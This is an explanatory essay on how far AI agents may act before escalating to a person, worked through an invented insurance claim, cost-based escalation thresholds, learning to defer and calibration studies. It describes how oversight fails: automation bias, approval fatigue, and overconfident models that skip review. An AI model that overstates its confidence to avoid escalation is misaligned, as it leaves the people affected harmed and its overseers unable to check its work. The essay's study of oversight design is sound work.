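# Setting limits on how far an AI system may reason before a person must judge

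## What does it mean to limit how far an AI system reasons on its own?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, whereas an ordinary chatbot only answers questions. It plans a series of steps, uses other software and chooses each next step based on what it has found so far, mostly without supervision. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a shift from systems that answer to systems that act. Whoever deploys an agent must decide which questions it may answer itself and which it must hand to a person. Handing over a question instead of acting on its own conclusion is called escalation, and the conditions for escalation determine how far the agent may go on its own.

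The interpretive boundary is the point past which an agent may not act on its own reading of facts or instructions without a person's judgement. The term is not settled. Baum and colleagues, for instance, use "authorisation boundaries" and "escalation triggers".

Insurance claims make a good example because a single small claim involves evidence, a contract and money. Agents of this kind are already on sale. Claims Journal's *Agentic Intelligence for Claims Dominates New Tech Launches* (2026) covers a CLARA Analytics product that the firm calls "an end-to-end AI workforce" for complex casualty and workers' compensation claims. According to Claims Journal's *AI Is Reshaping Insurance* (2026), insurers no longer treat AI as an experimental tool. The insurance claim described next is invented.

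### One claim, four places to stop

Suppose an insurer uses an agent to settle home claims under a policy that covers "sudden" water damage. A homeowner comes back from a weekend away to a flooded kitchen. She claims $9,000 and sends six photographs and a note from her plumber, who found a split hose behind the dishwasher. One photograph shows dark, swollen wood at the base of a cabinet, damage that usually takes weeks of damp to develop.

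The agent first has to work out from the facts what broke, when, and how long the water ran. The dark wood could come from a slow drip from the same hose before it split, or from an old, unrelated spill. The agent could stop here and ask for a visit from an adjuster, the insurer's employee who assesses damage.

If the agent carries on, it has to interpret the policy. If "sudden" describes the break in the hose, the policy covers the whole loss, however long the hose had been dripping. But the word might instead describe the damage, and then the policy doesn't cover the cabinet. This is interpretive ambiguity, where a rule has several reasonable readings that lead to different actions. The agent could stop here too and ask someone at the company how the company applies the word.

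The system then combines the two readings to reach a conclusion. Suppose it decides that the floor counts as sudden damage and the cabinet does not, so $6,500 is payable and $2,500 is not. It could show that answer to an adjuster and wait.

Finally it pays out. It transfers $6,500 and sends the homeowner a letter refusing the rest.

An error at one step in this chain carries through to later steps. If the agent mistook a shadow in the photograph for damp, the homeowner loses $2,500 even if the agent reads the policy correctly. An adjuster who looks only at the proposed payment will see a plausible amount and a sensible reason for it, and will have to check the photograph to find the mistake.

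### Limiting the reasoning or limiting the act

A limit on reasoning would forbid the agent to decide what "sudden" means, while a limit on acting would let it decide but hold back the transfer and the letter. Most rules in use limit acting, for practical reasons. Because a payment is a distinct event, the insurer can withhold the agent's access to the payment system, or block every transfer above $1,000 until an adjuster approves it, and can check afterwards whether the block held. Nobody can put a similar block between noticing a dark patch and taking it for old damp, and once the agent has described the patch as "old", it has already partly decided to refuse payment for the cabinet. Rules also focus on acts because a wrong conclusion doesn't harm the homeowner unless someone uses it.

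Limiting reasoning is also difficult because the agent has to interpret the clause to find out that it is ambiguous. An insurer that banned all interpretation of "sudden" would have to send every water claim to a person, including the many where both readings give the same answer. So a workable limit probably restricts what the agent does with a reading. The agent would be allowed to work out both senses of "sudden", but not to pick one and use it in the calculation.

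The limit on acting is plainest in weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which argues for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, describes the SGR-1, a sentry robot that South Korea installed for testing along the Demilitarized Zone in 2010. The robot detected people by heat and motion without human help and sent a warning to a command centre. Soldiers there could speak to the person and then decide whether to fire the robot's gun, although an engineering journal reported that it also had an automatic mode.

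Guarding only the act still lets a conclusion steer the decision merely by being on the screen. Human Rights Watch gives the example of the C-RAM, an American system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. A human operator is supposed to certify each target, but the military writer Peter W. Singer, quoted in the Human Rights Watch report, says the operator has half a second to override the machine, and few are willing to challenge what they take to be its better judgement. This tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking is called automation bias.

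The comparison is limited because an adjuster has an afternoon rather than half a second, and some of the deference Singer describes must come from lack of time. But a recommendation also changes how she reviews the claim, however long she has. If she opens the file and finds "pay $6,500, cabinet excluded as gradual damage," she will look at the cabinet photograph first, because the recommendation mentions it, and will read the clause already knowing which conclusion it is supposed to support. She will be checking the agent's answer for errors instead of working out for herself whether the policy covers the kitchen.

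This makes a popular position in the industry harder to hold than it sounds. Davis (2026), in *Why claims leaders want AI to automate tasks, not decisions*, reports that claims leaders prefer to keep decisions with people. Summarising a plumber's note is surely a task, but the summary can do much to decide the claim. If it leaves out the plumber's remark that the hose looked new, the adjuster loses the best evidence against a long slow leak. To honour the preference, an insurer might have the adjuster read the clause before seeing the agent's answer, or have the agent set out the case for each reading without a recommendation. Either would give up some of the speed that made the agent worth buying.

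### In, on and out of the loop

The standard terms for human involvement classify systems by who lets an action go ahead. Human Rights Watch applies them to robotic weapons. With a human in the loop, the robot can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it does both by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, it does both without human input. In insurance, an adjuster in the loop approves each payment before it goes out. An adjuster on the loop watches payments go out and can stop one. With the adjuster out of the loop, the AI agent makes payments without anyone watching.

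None of these labels describes how well the person can judge. Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets, recommends a response to an operator, who is in the loop by definition but must decide almost at once whether to fire. Supervision on the loop can be even more limited, and Human Rights Watch counts a weapon as fully autonomous if the human supervising it might as well be absent. The US Defense Department draws its lines a little differently. Its term "autonomous weapon system" also includes human-supervised weapons, as Human Rights Watch (2013) noted in a review of the department's policy. The same doubt arises with claims. If the agent pays forty claims an hour and the adjuster can properly read only five, she is on the loop in name only for the other thirty-five.

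Engineers had been working on finer distinctions for decades. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled vehicles, set out ten levels of automation, from a human who does everything to a computer that acts and ignores the human. Around the middle of the scale, the computer suggests one course of action and carries it out if the human approves; one level up, it goes ahead unless the human vetoes it within a set time. Those two levels correspond roughly to in the loop and on the loop. A list of levels later appeared in official design guidance, in the FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's human factors standard. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, asked which functions to automate as well as how far. They separated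 gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, each of which can have its own level. In the kitchen claim, the insurer might fully automate the reading of photographs but not automate payment at all. They also stressed that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. The adjuster who used to inspect kitchens now checks the system's conclusions about them. Critics of the original scale object that a single line from human to machine makes every gain in automation look like a loss of control, which it need not be. An agent that finds the two readings of "sudden" and presents them side by side has automated a good deal of work, and it may well leave the adjuster better placed to decide.

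### Asking too little and asking too much

Baum and colleagues point out that the in-the-loop and on-the-loop models developed around systems with identifiable moments for a person to step in, whereas an agent produces a stream of small actions. In their example, an agent handles the correspondence of a woman who leads a research group, at dozens of items an hour. If she approves every reply and every declined meeting, she is doing the job herself again through an intermediary.

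If she checks only the overall pattern, she will miss other things. Over a week, the agent has a reasonable ground for declining each meeting, such as a taken slot or a marginal topic. But students tend to ask at short notice, so the refusals fall mostly on them, and she considers supervising students one of her main duties. No single refusal would have shown her this. In the insurance case, an agent that always treats dark wood as a sign of gradual damage could write hundreds of refusals, each of them defensible, and over a winter turn down a large share of the claims from older houses. The pattern would show in the yearly totals, but only after the homeowners had paid for their own repairs.

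An agent that asks too little lets errors through. Asking too much wastes the time the agent was meant to save, and it also seems unsafe, because a person who has to approve a long run of requests pays less attention to each (approval fatigue). An adjuster on her two-hundredth approval of the day may be checking very little. Baum and colleagues make a related point through Sheridan's later account of supervision, which divides the supervisor's work into planning, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the result. Monitoring is the part people do worst over long periods, because their attention drifts and odd results start to look familiar.

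Baum and colleagues propose moving much of the human effort to before and after the agent's work. A person sets the agent's purposes, limits and escalation conditions in advance, then inspects what it did and revises the rules. They call this anticipatory oversight. It complements intervention during the work, since the escalation conditions determine when a person steps back in. They accept that nobody can write down every relevant consideration beforehand, so they include revision in the process. The insurer's first version of the rules will therefore miss cases, and some homeowners' claims will be decided under it.

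### What a limit can rest on

In the simplest escalation condition, the agent must escalate when the estimated probability that it is right falls below a threshold. Where to set the threshold depends on how much harm an error would do and how much work a review takes. But low confidence is only one reason to stop. Baum and colleagues list uncertainty, novelty, high stakes and signs of drift across many actions as possible triggers. For the kitchen claim, it helps to separate five grounds for escalation.

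- Doubt. The agent puts the chance that the dark wood is older than the split in the hose at 60%. Better evidence would help, and an adjuster with a moisture meter might settle the matter in ten minutes. Novelty belongs here too, since an agent that has never seen this kind of hose fail has less reason to trust its own estimate.
- Ambiguity. The agent may know exactly what happened in the kitchen and still not know whether "sudden" refers to the break or to the damage. No further photograph will tell it.
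- Consequence. The facts are clear and so is the wording, but the claim is for $400,000, or a refusal would leave a family with nowhere to live while they appeal. The insurer may want a person to look at such cases even when the agent is very probably right.
- Distance since the last check. The agent has settled three hundred claims since anyone looked at its work. Nothing about the next claim is unusual. The worry is that a small misreading early on has spread through everything after it.
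- The right to decide. After a regional flood, the insurer might choose to read "sudden" generously for a few months. The agent could predict that choice correctly and still have no authority to make it.

These grounds often select different cases. A $40 claim can depend on an ambiguous word while a claim for an entire house is clear, so a limit based on only one ground will miss cases that another would catch. The threshold is weakest when the agent never notices the second reading of "sudden", because it will then report high confidence and go on to pay the claim.

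The grounds also differ in how much they depend on the agent. An insurer can count dollars, or claims since the last check, without asking the agent, and it can write down in advance which decisions belong to the coverage manager. Doubt and ambiguity are harder to observe from outside, so a limit based on them usually depends on the agent recognising its own uncertainty. An agent that has misread the photograph may also misjudge how uncertain it should be.

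## At what level of doubt should a decision go to a person?

Suppose for now that the agent judges its own uncertainty correctly. The insurer then needs only two figures to calculate the escalation threshold: the cost of having a person look at a claim (the review cost) and the cost of acting on a wrong conclusion (the error cost).

### The basic rule

Call the review cost c, the error cost L and the agent's probability of being right p. An agent that acts is wrong with probability 1 − p, so acting costs (1 − p)L on average. If the reviewer always finds the right answer, escalating costs c. Escalation is therefore cheaper when c is less than (1 − p)L, which rearranges to:

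escalate when p < 1 − c/L

For example, an insurer might use an AI agent to settle small claims. If a few minutes' review by an adjuster costs £5 and a wrong decision costs £100, the confidence threshold is 1 − 5/100, or 95%. When the agent is 97% sure, its expected error cost is £3, which is less than the £5 review, so it should act. When it is 90% sure, the expected error cost is £10, so the claim should go to the adjuster.

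The threshold depends only on the ratio of the cost of a review to the cost of a mistake. A £5 review and a £100 mistake give a threshold of 95%, as do a £50 review and a £1,000 mistake. If reviews become half as expensive, the threshold rises to 97.5%, and the insurer should send more decisions to a person.

The rule is much older than AI agents. The engineer C. K. Chow worked it out for machines that read printed characters on cheques and other business documents, in two papers reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). Worn print could make a character ambiguous, so Chow's 1957 paper let the machine reject it. A rejection cost more than a correct reading but less than a misreading, and the machine chose the decision with the lowest expected cost. The 1970 paper put the rule in the form used here. The machine rejects a character when the probability of its most likely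 reading is below 1 − t, where t is the cost of a rejection on a scale from 0 for a correct reading to 1 for an error. If a rejection costs £5 and an error costs £100, t is 0.05.

Chow also worked out how many rejections it takes to prevent an error. It usually takes more than one, because some rejected characters would have been read correctly. At the threshold, each extra rejection prevents t errors on average. If the insurer raises its threshold slightly above 95%, the system would have decided only about 5 in 100 of the extra claims sent to adjusters wrongly. The insurer then pays for twenty £5 reviews to catch one £100 error, so it breaks even, and any further rise loses money.

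In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) apply the same rule to language models. They prove that 1 − c/L is the only threshold that minimises expected cost, provided the model's confidence is calibrated, so that, for example, 80% of the answers it gives 80% confidence are right. They also prove that a constant bias adds cost, and that a larger bias adds more. An agent that always overrates its chance of being right by four percentage points will pass a 95% threshold when its true chance is just over 91%. It then accepts an expected loss of nearly £9 to save a £5 review.

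### A reviewer who can be wrong

Adjusters make mistakes too. Suppose the reviewer is right with probability q, and her errors cost as much as the agent's. Escalating now costs c + (1 − q)L, the price of the review plus the expected cost of her mistakes. Comparing that with (1 − p)L gives a lower threshold:

escalate when p < q − c/L

A reviewer who is right 90% of the time brings the threshold down from 95% to 85%.

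| Agent's chance of being right | Cost of acting | Cost of escalating, perfect reviewer | Cost of escalating, 90% reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | £3 | £5 | £15 |
| 90% | £10 | £5 | £15 |
| 85% | £15 | £5 | £15 |
| 80% | £20 | £5 | £15 |

At 90% the agent and the adjuster are equally reliable, so spending £5 on her time gains nothing. Between 85% and 90% she is the better judge, but the improvement is worth less than the £5.

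Escalation is never worthwhile if the threshold is below the lowest confidence the agent can have. On a yes-or-no question, that lowest confidence is 50%, because below that the agent would prefer the other answer. If an error costs £100 and the reviewer is right 90% of the time, a review that costs £40 or more is never worth buying. If the review costs £5 instead, a reviewer who is right 55% of the time or less is never worth asking. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) gives the corresponding limit for Chow's rule with two possible answers: a rejection must cost less than half as much as an error, because random guessing is right half the time.

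Escalation is also worthless if the reviewer just repeats the agent's answer, because her accuracy then equals the agent's on every claim and no level of doubt justifies the £5. The q in the formula has to be her accuracy under normal working conditions, with the agent's recommendation on the screen and any automation bias it causes. An insurer that measures q by testing adjusters who read claims unaided will probably set the threshold too high.

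As the cost of an error grows, the threshold approaches q, the reviewer's accuracy, but never passes it. If a mistake would cost £1 million and the only reviewer is right 90% of the time, an agent that is 92% sure should go ahead without asking her, because she is more likely to be wrong. This still looks perverse, and I think most insurers would refuse to work that way. For a decision that size, the insurer can afford a better reviewer. A panel that charged £2,000 and was right 99% of the time would raise the threshold to 98.8%.

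Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives the threshold q − c/L for a small language model that hands work to a stronger one, but cautions that q is not constant. In a test on 257 programming tasks, the stronger model solved 81% of the tasks but only 56% (54 of 97) of those the small model had failed. Problems that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. If the same holds for people, an adjuster who is right on 90% of all claims might be right on only 70% of those that are hard for the agent, and the threshold for those claims would be 65%.

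### Handing over unfinished work

The analysis so far assumes that the agent finishes its work before anyone decides whether to escalate. Shaikh is mainly concerned with a model that might stop partway. If the only choice is between escalating now and finishing the job, the cost of the remaining work counts in favour of escalating, and the threshold becomes q − c/L + r/L, where r is that remaining cost. With £2 of work left on a claim, the 85% threshold rises to 87%. Money already spent does not affect the threshold.

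But the agent can also keep working and decide later. The simple comparison leaves out the value of waiting when the next document might settle the question. Shaikh measured this value in a simulation with forty steps of work. The penalty was 1 for an error, 0.15 for escalating and 0.002 for each step. With these penalties and a stronger model that was right 90% of the time, the threshold at the last step was 75%.

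The simple rule started with a threshold of 82.8%. Since the small model began with a 60% chance of success, the rule escalated 62% of tasks at the first step. The policy that accounted for the value of waiting kept its threshold between 2% and 8% until the last step, when no more evidence could arrive, then raised it to 75%. It escalated 40% of tasks, compared with 68% under the simple rule, got 96.0% right instead of 93.4%, and cost less. The 96% is higher than the stronger model's own 90%, which Shaikh attributes to the constant q and tells readers to ignore.

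In the kitchen claim, if reading the plumber's note costs a penny, an agent that notices the dark wood should read it before calling an adjuster. But if the next step is expensive, such as a £60 damp survey, the agent should hand over the claim at once, because escalating to the 90% reviewer costs £15 in all.

Shaikh's programming test provides some supporting evidence from real models. A small model handed the task to a second model as soon as its estimated chance of success fell below 50%. It handed over 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through, and the pair solved 74.7%, against 62.3% for the small model alone. Together they generated slightly less text than the small model alone, because many attempts that were going to fail ended early. Letting the small model finish every task before any handover gave about the same accuracy as handing over early, but took 41% more text than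 the small model alone. However, the test used one fixed threshold, so the rising schedule remains untested on real models. The second model also started work immediately, whereas a human adjuster may not open the file for hours.

All of this depends on accurately estimating whether the model will succeed. In the simulation, Shaikh made 30% of the tasks the small model would fail look like successes. The escalation rate fell from 47% to 37%, even as accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%.

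### Learning where the person is better

People are good at different things, which a single figure for q does not show. Suppose an adjuster who used to be a plumber is right on 97% of burst-pipe claims but only 70% of electrical ones. At the usual prices, the threshold is 92% for pipe claims and 65% for electrical ones. An agent should therefore ask her about a pipe claim when it is 90% sure, but not about an electrical claim when it is 75% sure, even though it is more confident about the pipe claim.

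Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, called this approach learning to defer. In their example, a model that screens for melanoma is poor at spotting the non-pigmented kind and has low confidence on those cases. An ordinary reject option would pass them to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its low confidence. Madras et al. prove that learning to defer reduces to Chow's kind of rejection when the person's expected loss is the same on every case.

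Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show how to train such a system. They add "hand over" to the list of possible answers. Each training case includes the true answer and the expert's answer, and the system earns credit for giving the true answer or for handing over a case that the expert got right. They prove that the best rule is to hand over a case whenever the expert is at least as likely as the system to be right about it. Adding a penalty for asking makes the threshold q − c/L again, with a separate q for each case.

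Training a classifier together with its deferral rule can give better results than training it for accuracy alone and adding the rule afterward. In the second approach, developers build the most accurate system possible, estimate its confidence and the expert's on each case, and let the more confident one decide. This works with an unlimited model and unlimited data, but Mozannar and Sontag give an example where it fails. Their classifier can only draw a straight line through the data, which contains two groups of cases. The expert is perfect on the larger group, which no straight line can sort. A classifier trained for overall accuracy is fitted to both groups at once and probably fits neither. One trained together with the deferral rule can leave the larger group to the expert and get the smaller one right.

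To use learning to defer, the insurer would need its adjusters' own answers on a good sample of claims, including the kinds the agent usually settles alone, and some way of knowing which answers were right. Madras and colleagues simulated their human decision-makers because real decisions were hard to obtain, and Mozannar and Sontag used synthetic experts for much of their testing. The case for the method is therefore strong in theory but weaker for actual adjusters. Researchers have since extended it to a choice among several experts, in *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), and to experts who vary, in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026). An insurer whose adjusters have different expertise, such as plumbing and electrical work, would want at least the first extension.

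### One person, many agents

A £5 review also assumes that the adjuster is free. If she has a queue, every question delays the ones behind it.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person. Each agent has its own task and lacks one fact, which may or may not be in the records. In each period, an agent can search for the fact or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can also submit a question to the person, who is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. The model penalizes searches, interruptions, answers and delay.

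A failed search is evidence that the records don't contain the fact. If there is a 60% chance that they do, and each search would then find it half the time, the first search has a 30% chance of succeeding. After four failures, the next has about a 4% chance.

Wang and colleagues prove that an agent with no other work left needs only to count its failed searches to decide when to ask a person and when to stop searching. It submits its question when the count reaches an asking threshold. While the question waits, the agent keeps searching until the count reaches a stopping threshold, and it withdraws the question if it finds the fact first. In their worked example, the penalty is 1 for a period of delay, 1 for an answer and 0.1 for a search, and the person is available half the time. The stopping threshold is then five failures, while the asking threshold depends on the penalty for interrupting.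 If that penalty is 1.5 or less, the agent asks immediately. At 3 it asks after one failure, and at 8 after three. At 60 it asks after six, one more than the stopping threshold, because finding the fact itself would still avoid the penalty for interrupting.

In the model, an agent with other work to do can be better off asking a person sooner, because it can do that work while it waits for the answer. Searching the records first would delay that work. An agent with nothing else to do loses time while it waits, so it may as well search first. In the kitchen claim, an agent that still has to price the new floor should ask the coverage manager straight away what "sudden" means and price the floor in the meantime. If it has already priced the floor, it should look through earlier claims before asking her.

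Wang and colleagues analyse a simple version in which one search settles whether the fact is in the records. If there is a 50% chance that it is, adding one unit of other work changes the best first move from searching to asking, and raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. When they allowed repeated searches, an extra unit of work also raised the expected number of human answers in at least 88% of the settings they examined. An insurer that rates its agents by how seldom they ask would therefore penalise some of them for using the adjuster's time well.

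When agents share a person, the priority of each task also depends on which other tasks are waiting. In another of the paper's examples, the person should answer an urgent task first when only one other task is waiting. If a third task is added that only she can resolve, she should start with the less urgent of the original two, because the agent with the urgent task will probably find its own answer, leaving her free for the third task.

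Their remedy is to charge each question for the delay it causes others. If two tasks both need the person to proceed, the charge is the average wait for the person multiplied by the lower of the two tasks' delay costs. The threshold formula can include delay in the same way. If a £5 review also causes £10 of delay elsewhere, its total cost is £15, and with a 90% reviewer the threshold drops from 85% to 75%. The agents should therefore settle more claims alone on busy days than on quiet ones.

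In simulations, a policy built on these charges had an average loss 18% to 31% lower than three simple rules, such as always asking the person, or searching once and then asking. Its loss was also lower than that of a policy that valued each task correctly but ignored the queue, by 2% with four tasks and 12% with forty-eight. When it underestimated how often the person was available, it did slightly worse on average than the policy that ignored the queue.

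The model leaves out the danger that the threshold formula addresses, because its agents know which fact they lack, never act on a guess, and get only correct answers from the records and from the person. It therefore helps decide when an agent that knows it needs help should ask for it, but is of little use for an agent that wrongly thinks it can manage without help.

### Disputing the prices

The insurer can work out the £5 from its payroll, but the £100 is harder to estimate. Chow's 1957 paper treats the loss from each kind of mistake as "given in advance", which is reasonable for a misread digit on a cheque. When the insurer wrongly refuses a claim for a kitchen cabinet, it can add up the cost of an appeal and perhaps of a lost customer, but it has no figure for the harm to a family that lives with rotting wood for months.

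Moderate mistakes in estimating the cost of an error do limited harm. Suppose an error really costs £200 and the insurer has used £100. With a perfect reviewer, the agent will settle claims alone when it is between 95% and 97.5% sure, though it should refer them. The expected loss on each is at most £5, because acting and asking cost nearly the same near the threshold. Mistakes of a factor of ten are more serious.

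The insurer is also likely to underestimate the cost of a mistake, because it pays for the review while the homeowner bears most of the cost of a wrong refusal. If the insurer counts only the £20 it spends on an average complaint, and a review costs £5, the threshold falls to 1 − 5/20, or 75%. The agent then also decides alone on claims where it is between 75% and 95% sure. The formula doesn't prevent this, but setting separate prices for wrong refusals and wrong payments would help. Chow's 1957 version allowed separate prices for different errors, on the ground that misreading a four as an asterisk may be less serious than misreading it as a nine. If a wrong refusal were priced at £500 and a wrong payment at £100, the agent would need to be 99% sure to refuse and 95% sure to pay.

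Even when the prices are well chosen, the formula minimises a total, which can hide who the errors affect. If the adjuster misjudges claims from older houses, sending her more of them hurts those owners, even if the average improves. Madras and colleagues address this by adding a penalty to the training objective when error rates differ between groups, though somebody still has to decide how large the penalty should be.

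The hardest objection concerns rare disasters. Suppose that one wrong decision in 10,000 leads to a £1 million loss, say because the agent dismissed damp near the wiring and the house later burned down. That raises the average cost of an error from £100 to £200 and, with a perfect reviewer, the threshold from 95% to 97.5%. If the true rate is one in 1,000, the disasters add £1,000 to the average and the threshold is about 99.5%. An insurer with records of 500 past errors would probably have seen no such fire at either rate. So the threshold can depend mostly on a number that nobody has the data to estimate. This is a good reason to require a person's decision for some irreversible actions, however confident the agent is.

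For ordinary claims, the best reply to these objections is that any threshold sets a price on an error, even if nobody names it. A manager who orders a 95% threshold because it sounds prudent, with reviews at £5, has valued an error at £100. An agent with no instructions on the matter also has an implicit threshold, and DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that these hidden thresholds vary widely between language models. A homeowner can't challenge a threshold hidden in a model, but if the price is stated, she can argue that £20 leaves out her kitchen, and a regulator can ask where the figure came from.

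Shaikh recommends keeping the estimated probability separate from the prices for a related reason. If the insurer loses the argument and raises the error cost to £100, it can recalculate the threshold the same day without retraining, and use its logs to identify which past claims would have gone to a person under the new figure. The homeowner can contest the price only if the insurer discloses it, and an insurer that has settled on £20 has little reason to do so.

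## Can an AI system tell when a question exceeds its competence?

The threshold formula works only for a calibrated agent, one whose stated confidence matches how often it is right. To check calibration, an insurer can take, say, 1,000 old claims whose correct answers are now known and group them by the confidence the agent stated at the time.

| Stated confidence | Claims | Right, if calibrated | Actually right |
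|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 400 | 396 | 372 (93%) |
| 96% | 300 | 288 | 264 (88%) |
| 90% | 200 | 180 | 160 (80%) |
| 70% | 100 | 70 | 60 (60%) |

With a £5 review, a £100 error and a perfect reviewer, the threshold is 95%, so the agent settles the 700 claims in the first two rows without review. By its own figures, it should get 16 of them wrong, at a cost of £1,600, compared with £3,500 to review them all. It actually gets 64 wrong, at a cost of £6,400, so all 700 should have gone to an adjuster.

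The confidence figures in the table are still useful because the agent was right more often when it was more confident. An insurer with these records could recalibrate, reading 99% as 93% and 96% as 88%. Researchers therefore measure two things separately. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and results, weighted by the number of cases. Here it is 7.8 percentage points. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. An agent that stated 85.6% for every claim would be perfectly calibrated on these 1,000 claims, but its confidence figures would not help the insurer choose which ones to escalate.

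### How far confidence and results diverge

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested this on open problems in mathematics. In August 2026 they had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, with a probability for each. They removed problems that were already solved or had no clear true-or-false form, which left 87. The model's average stated probability was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved only nine.

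The model's probabilities were better for ranking the problems than for predicting how often it would solve them. It solved three of the eight problems to which it had given a probability in the eighties (percent), but only two of the 42 in the fifties, and the AUROC was 0.714. Since the percentages in both ranges were far too high, a mathematician with limited time would do well to use them only to decide which problems to look at first.

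Part of the gap probably arises because the model kept only problems for which its estimate was high, which favours estimates that are too high. An escalation threshold selects in the same way. The claims on which the agent's confidence exceeds 95% include those it really understands and those where its confidence is most inflated, so an insurer that checks calibration over all claims may miss overconfidence concentrated among the ones the agent settles alone.

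The gap between confidence and accuracy is smaller on ordinary questions, but still expensive. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of agents that answer questions from evidence, found that GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. At the insurer's prices, skipping a £5 review on that basis would mean an expected loss of £18 per claim. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried.

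Agents seem to judge their competence less well on long tasks. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents halfway through a task stated 77% confidence on average but succeeded 31% of the time, and doubt early in a task predicted failure poorly. This weakens the case for handing over unfinished work, which saves money only if the agent can predict failure. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), training somewhat improved failure prediction at the first step, raising AUROC from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70.

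Overconfidence is common but not universal. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four agents that forecast the tournament's 104 matches were underconfident, because their top picks won more often than they had predicted. Favourites did unusually well in that tournament, which may partly explain the result. For agents that take actions, *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reaches the same conclusion as the mathematics study, that stated confidence can rank cases but needs recalibration before it is used as a probability.

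### What models do when they may escalate

A model's stated percentage may also have little to do with when it escalates. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, who proved the threshold formula optimal for a calibrated model, tested this by giving eight models from four families the records of real human decisions: whether hotel guests kept their bookings, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. They used a fifth set, of moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, as a secondary check.

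Each test had two turns. In the first, the model predicted what the person had decided. In the second, it saw its prediction and chose to implement it or to escalate. Most prompts also included a signal, a sentence reporting how well a simple rule predicted such cases (for example, that the lender approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700).

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju compared cases with different signals to find each model's implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. GPT-5-mini's was about 53%, so it would act when it was barely more likely to be right than wrong. GPT-5-nano, from the same family, had a threshold of 91%. The thresholds for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B were above 100%, meaning the line fitted to their behaviour predicts escalation more than half the time even at perfect accuracy. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted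 its threshold.

They then removed the signal, so each model had to rely on its own sense of its accuracy. If a model escalated as often as it had when the signal was 90%, they inferred that it was behaving as though it were 90% accurate. This inferred accuracy exceeded the real accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case (66%). Inferred accuracy averaged between 76% and 97%, depending on the model, while real accuracy was between 75% and 80%.

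GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an inferred estimate of its own accuracy of 80% against an actual 78%. But it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 points on some loan cases and overestimated it by up to 27 on some toxic comments, and these errors cancelled out in the average. An insurer that tested it only on a mixed batch of claims would have approved it. The method is indirect, since nobody asked the models for a percentage and their escalation decisions were noisy, but it measures how a model acts when it is uncertain, which is what costs the insurer money.

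DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested whether instructions could fix this. They treated an error as four times as bad as escalating, which puts the threshold at 75%, and counted how often two models made the better choice by that measure when given the signal.

| | Baseline | Costs stated | More reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.0% | 63.9% | 61.9% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 64.7% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 87.1% |

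Stating the costs barely helped the Qwen model unless it was also allowed to reason about them. Reasoning without stated costs made its predictions more accurate but also made it escalate less, so its overall performance did not improve.

Fine-tuning the Qwen model on worked examples did better still. Each example read the accuracy from the signal, multiplied the error rate by the penalty for an error and compared the result with the penalty for escalating. The fine-tuned model made the right choice essentially 100% of the time, even on the film ratings, which were not in its training data.

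Without the signal, the score fell to about 84%. The trained model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure, usually somewhere between 75% and 85%. Even the 84% overstates its ability, because any figure in that range leads to the right choice when errors are treated as much less or much more serious than escalating. When errors were treated as four times as bad as escalating, the model chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time, and guessing would get 50%. The training therefore taught the model to calculate when to escalate much more than it taught it to judge its own accuracy. The insurer would have to supply the accuracy figure from its own records of how the agent has done on similar claims.

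### Noticing that something is missing

In those tests the model could not get more information. Agents at work also run into gaps that a colleague could fill in a minute if the agent noticed them and asked. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, built 300 tasks to test whether agents do this. Half were repairs to real software and half were database questions. Annotators planted 1,131 gaps in the tasks. Of these, 42% were missing facts, such as how short a pit stop must be to count as "quick", 36% were ambiguous requests, such as a filter for "countries in the Middle East", and 22% were contradictions.

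The agent could question a simulated colleague, played by another language model, which gave the missing answer only if the agent asked about one of the gaps. The annotators chose gaps that an agent could neither guess nor look up. They dropped any task that models passed more than 5% of the time without asking.

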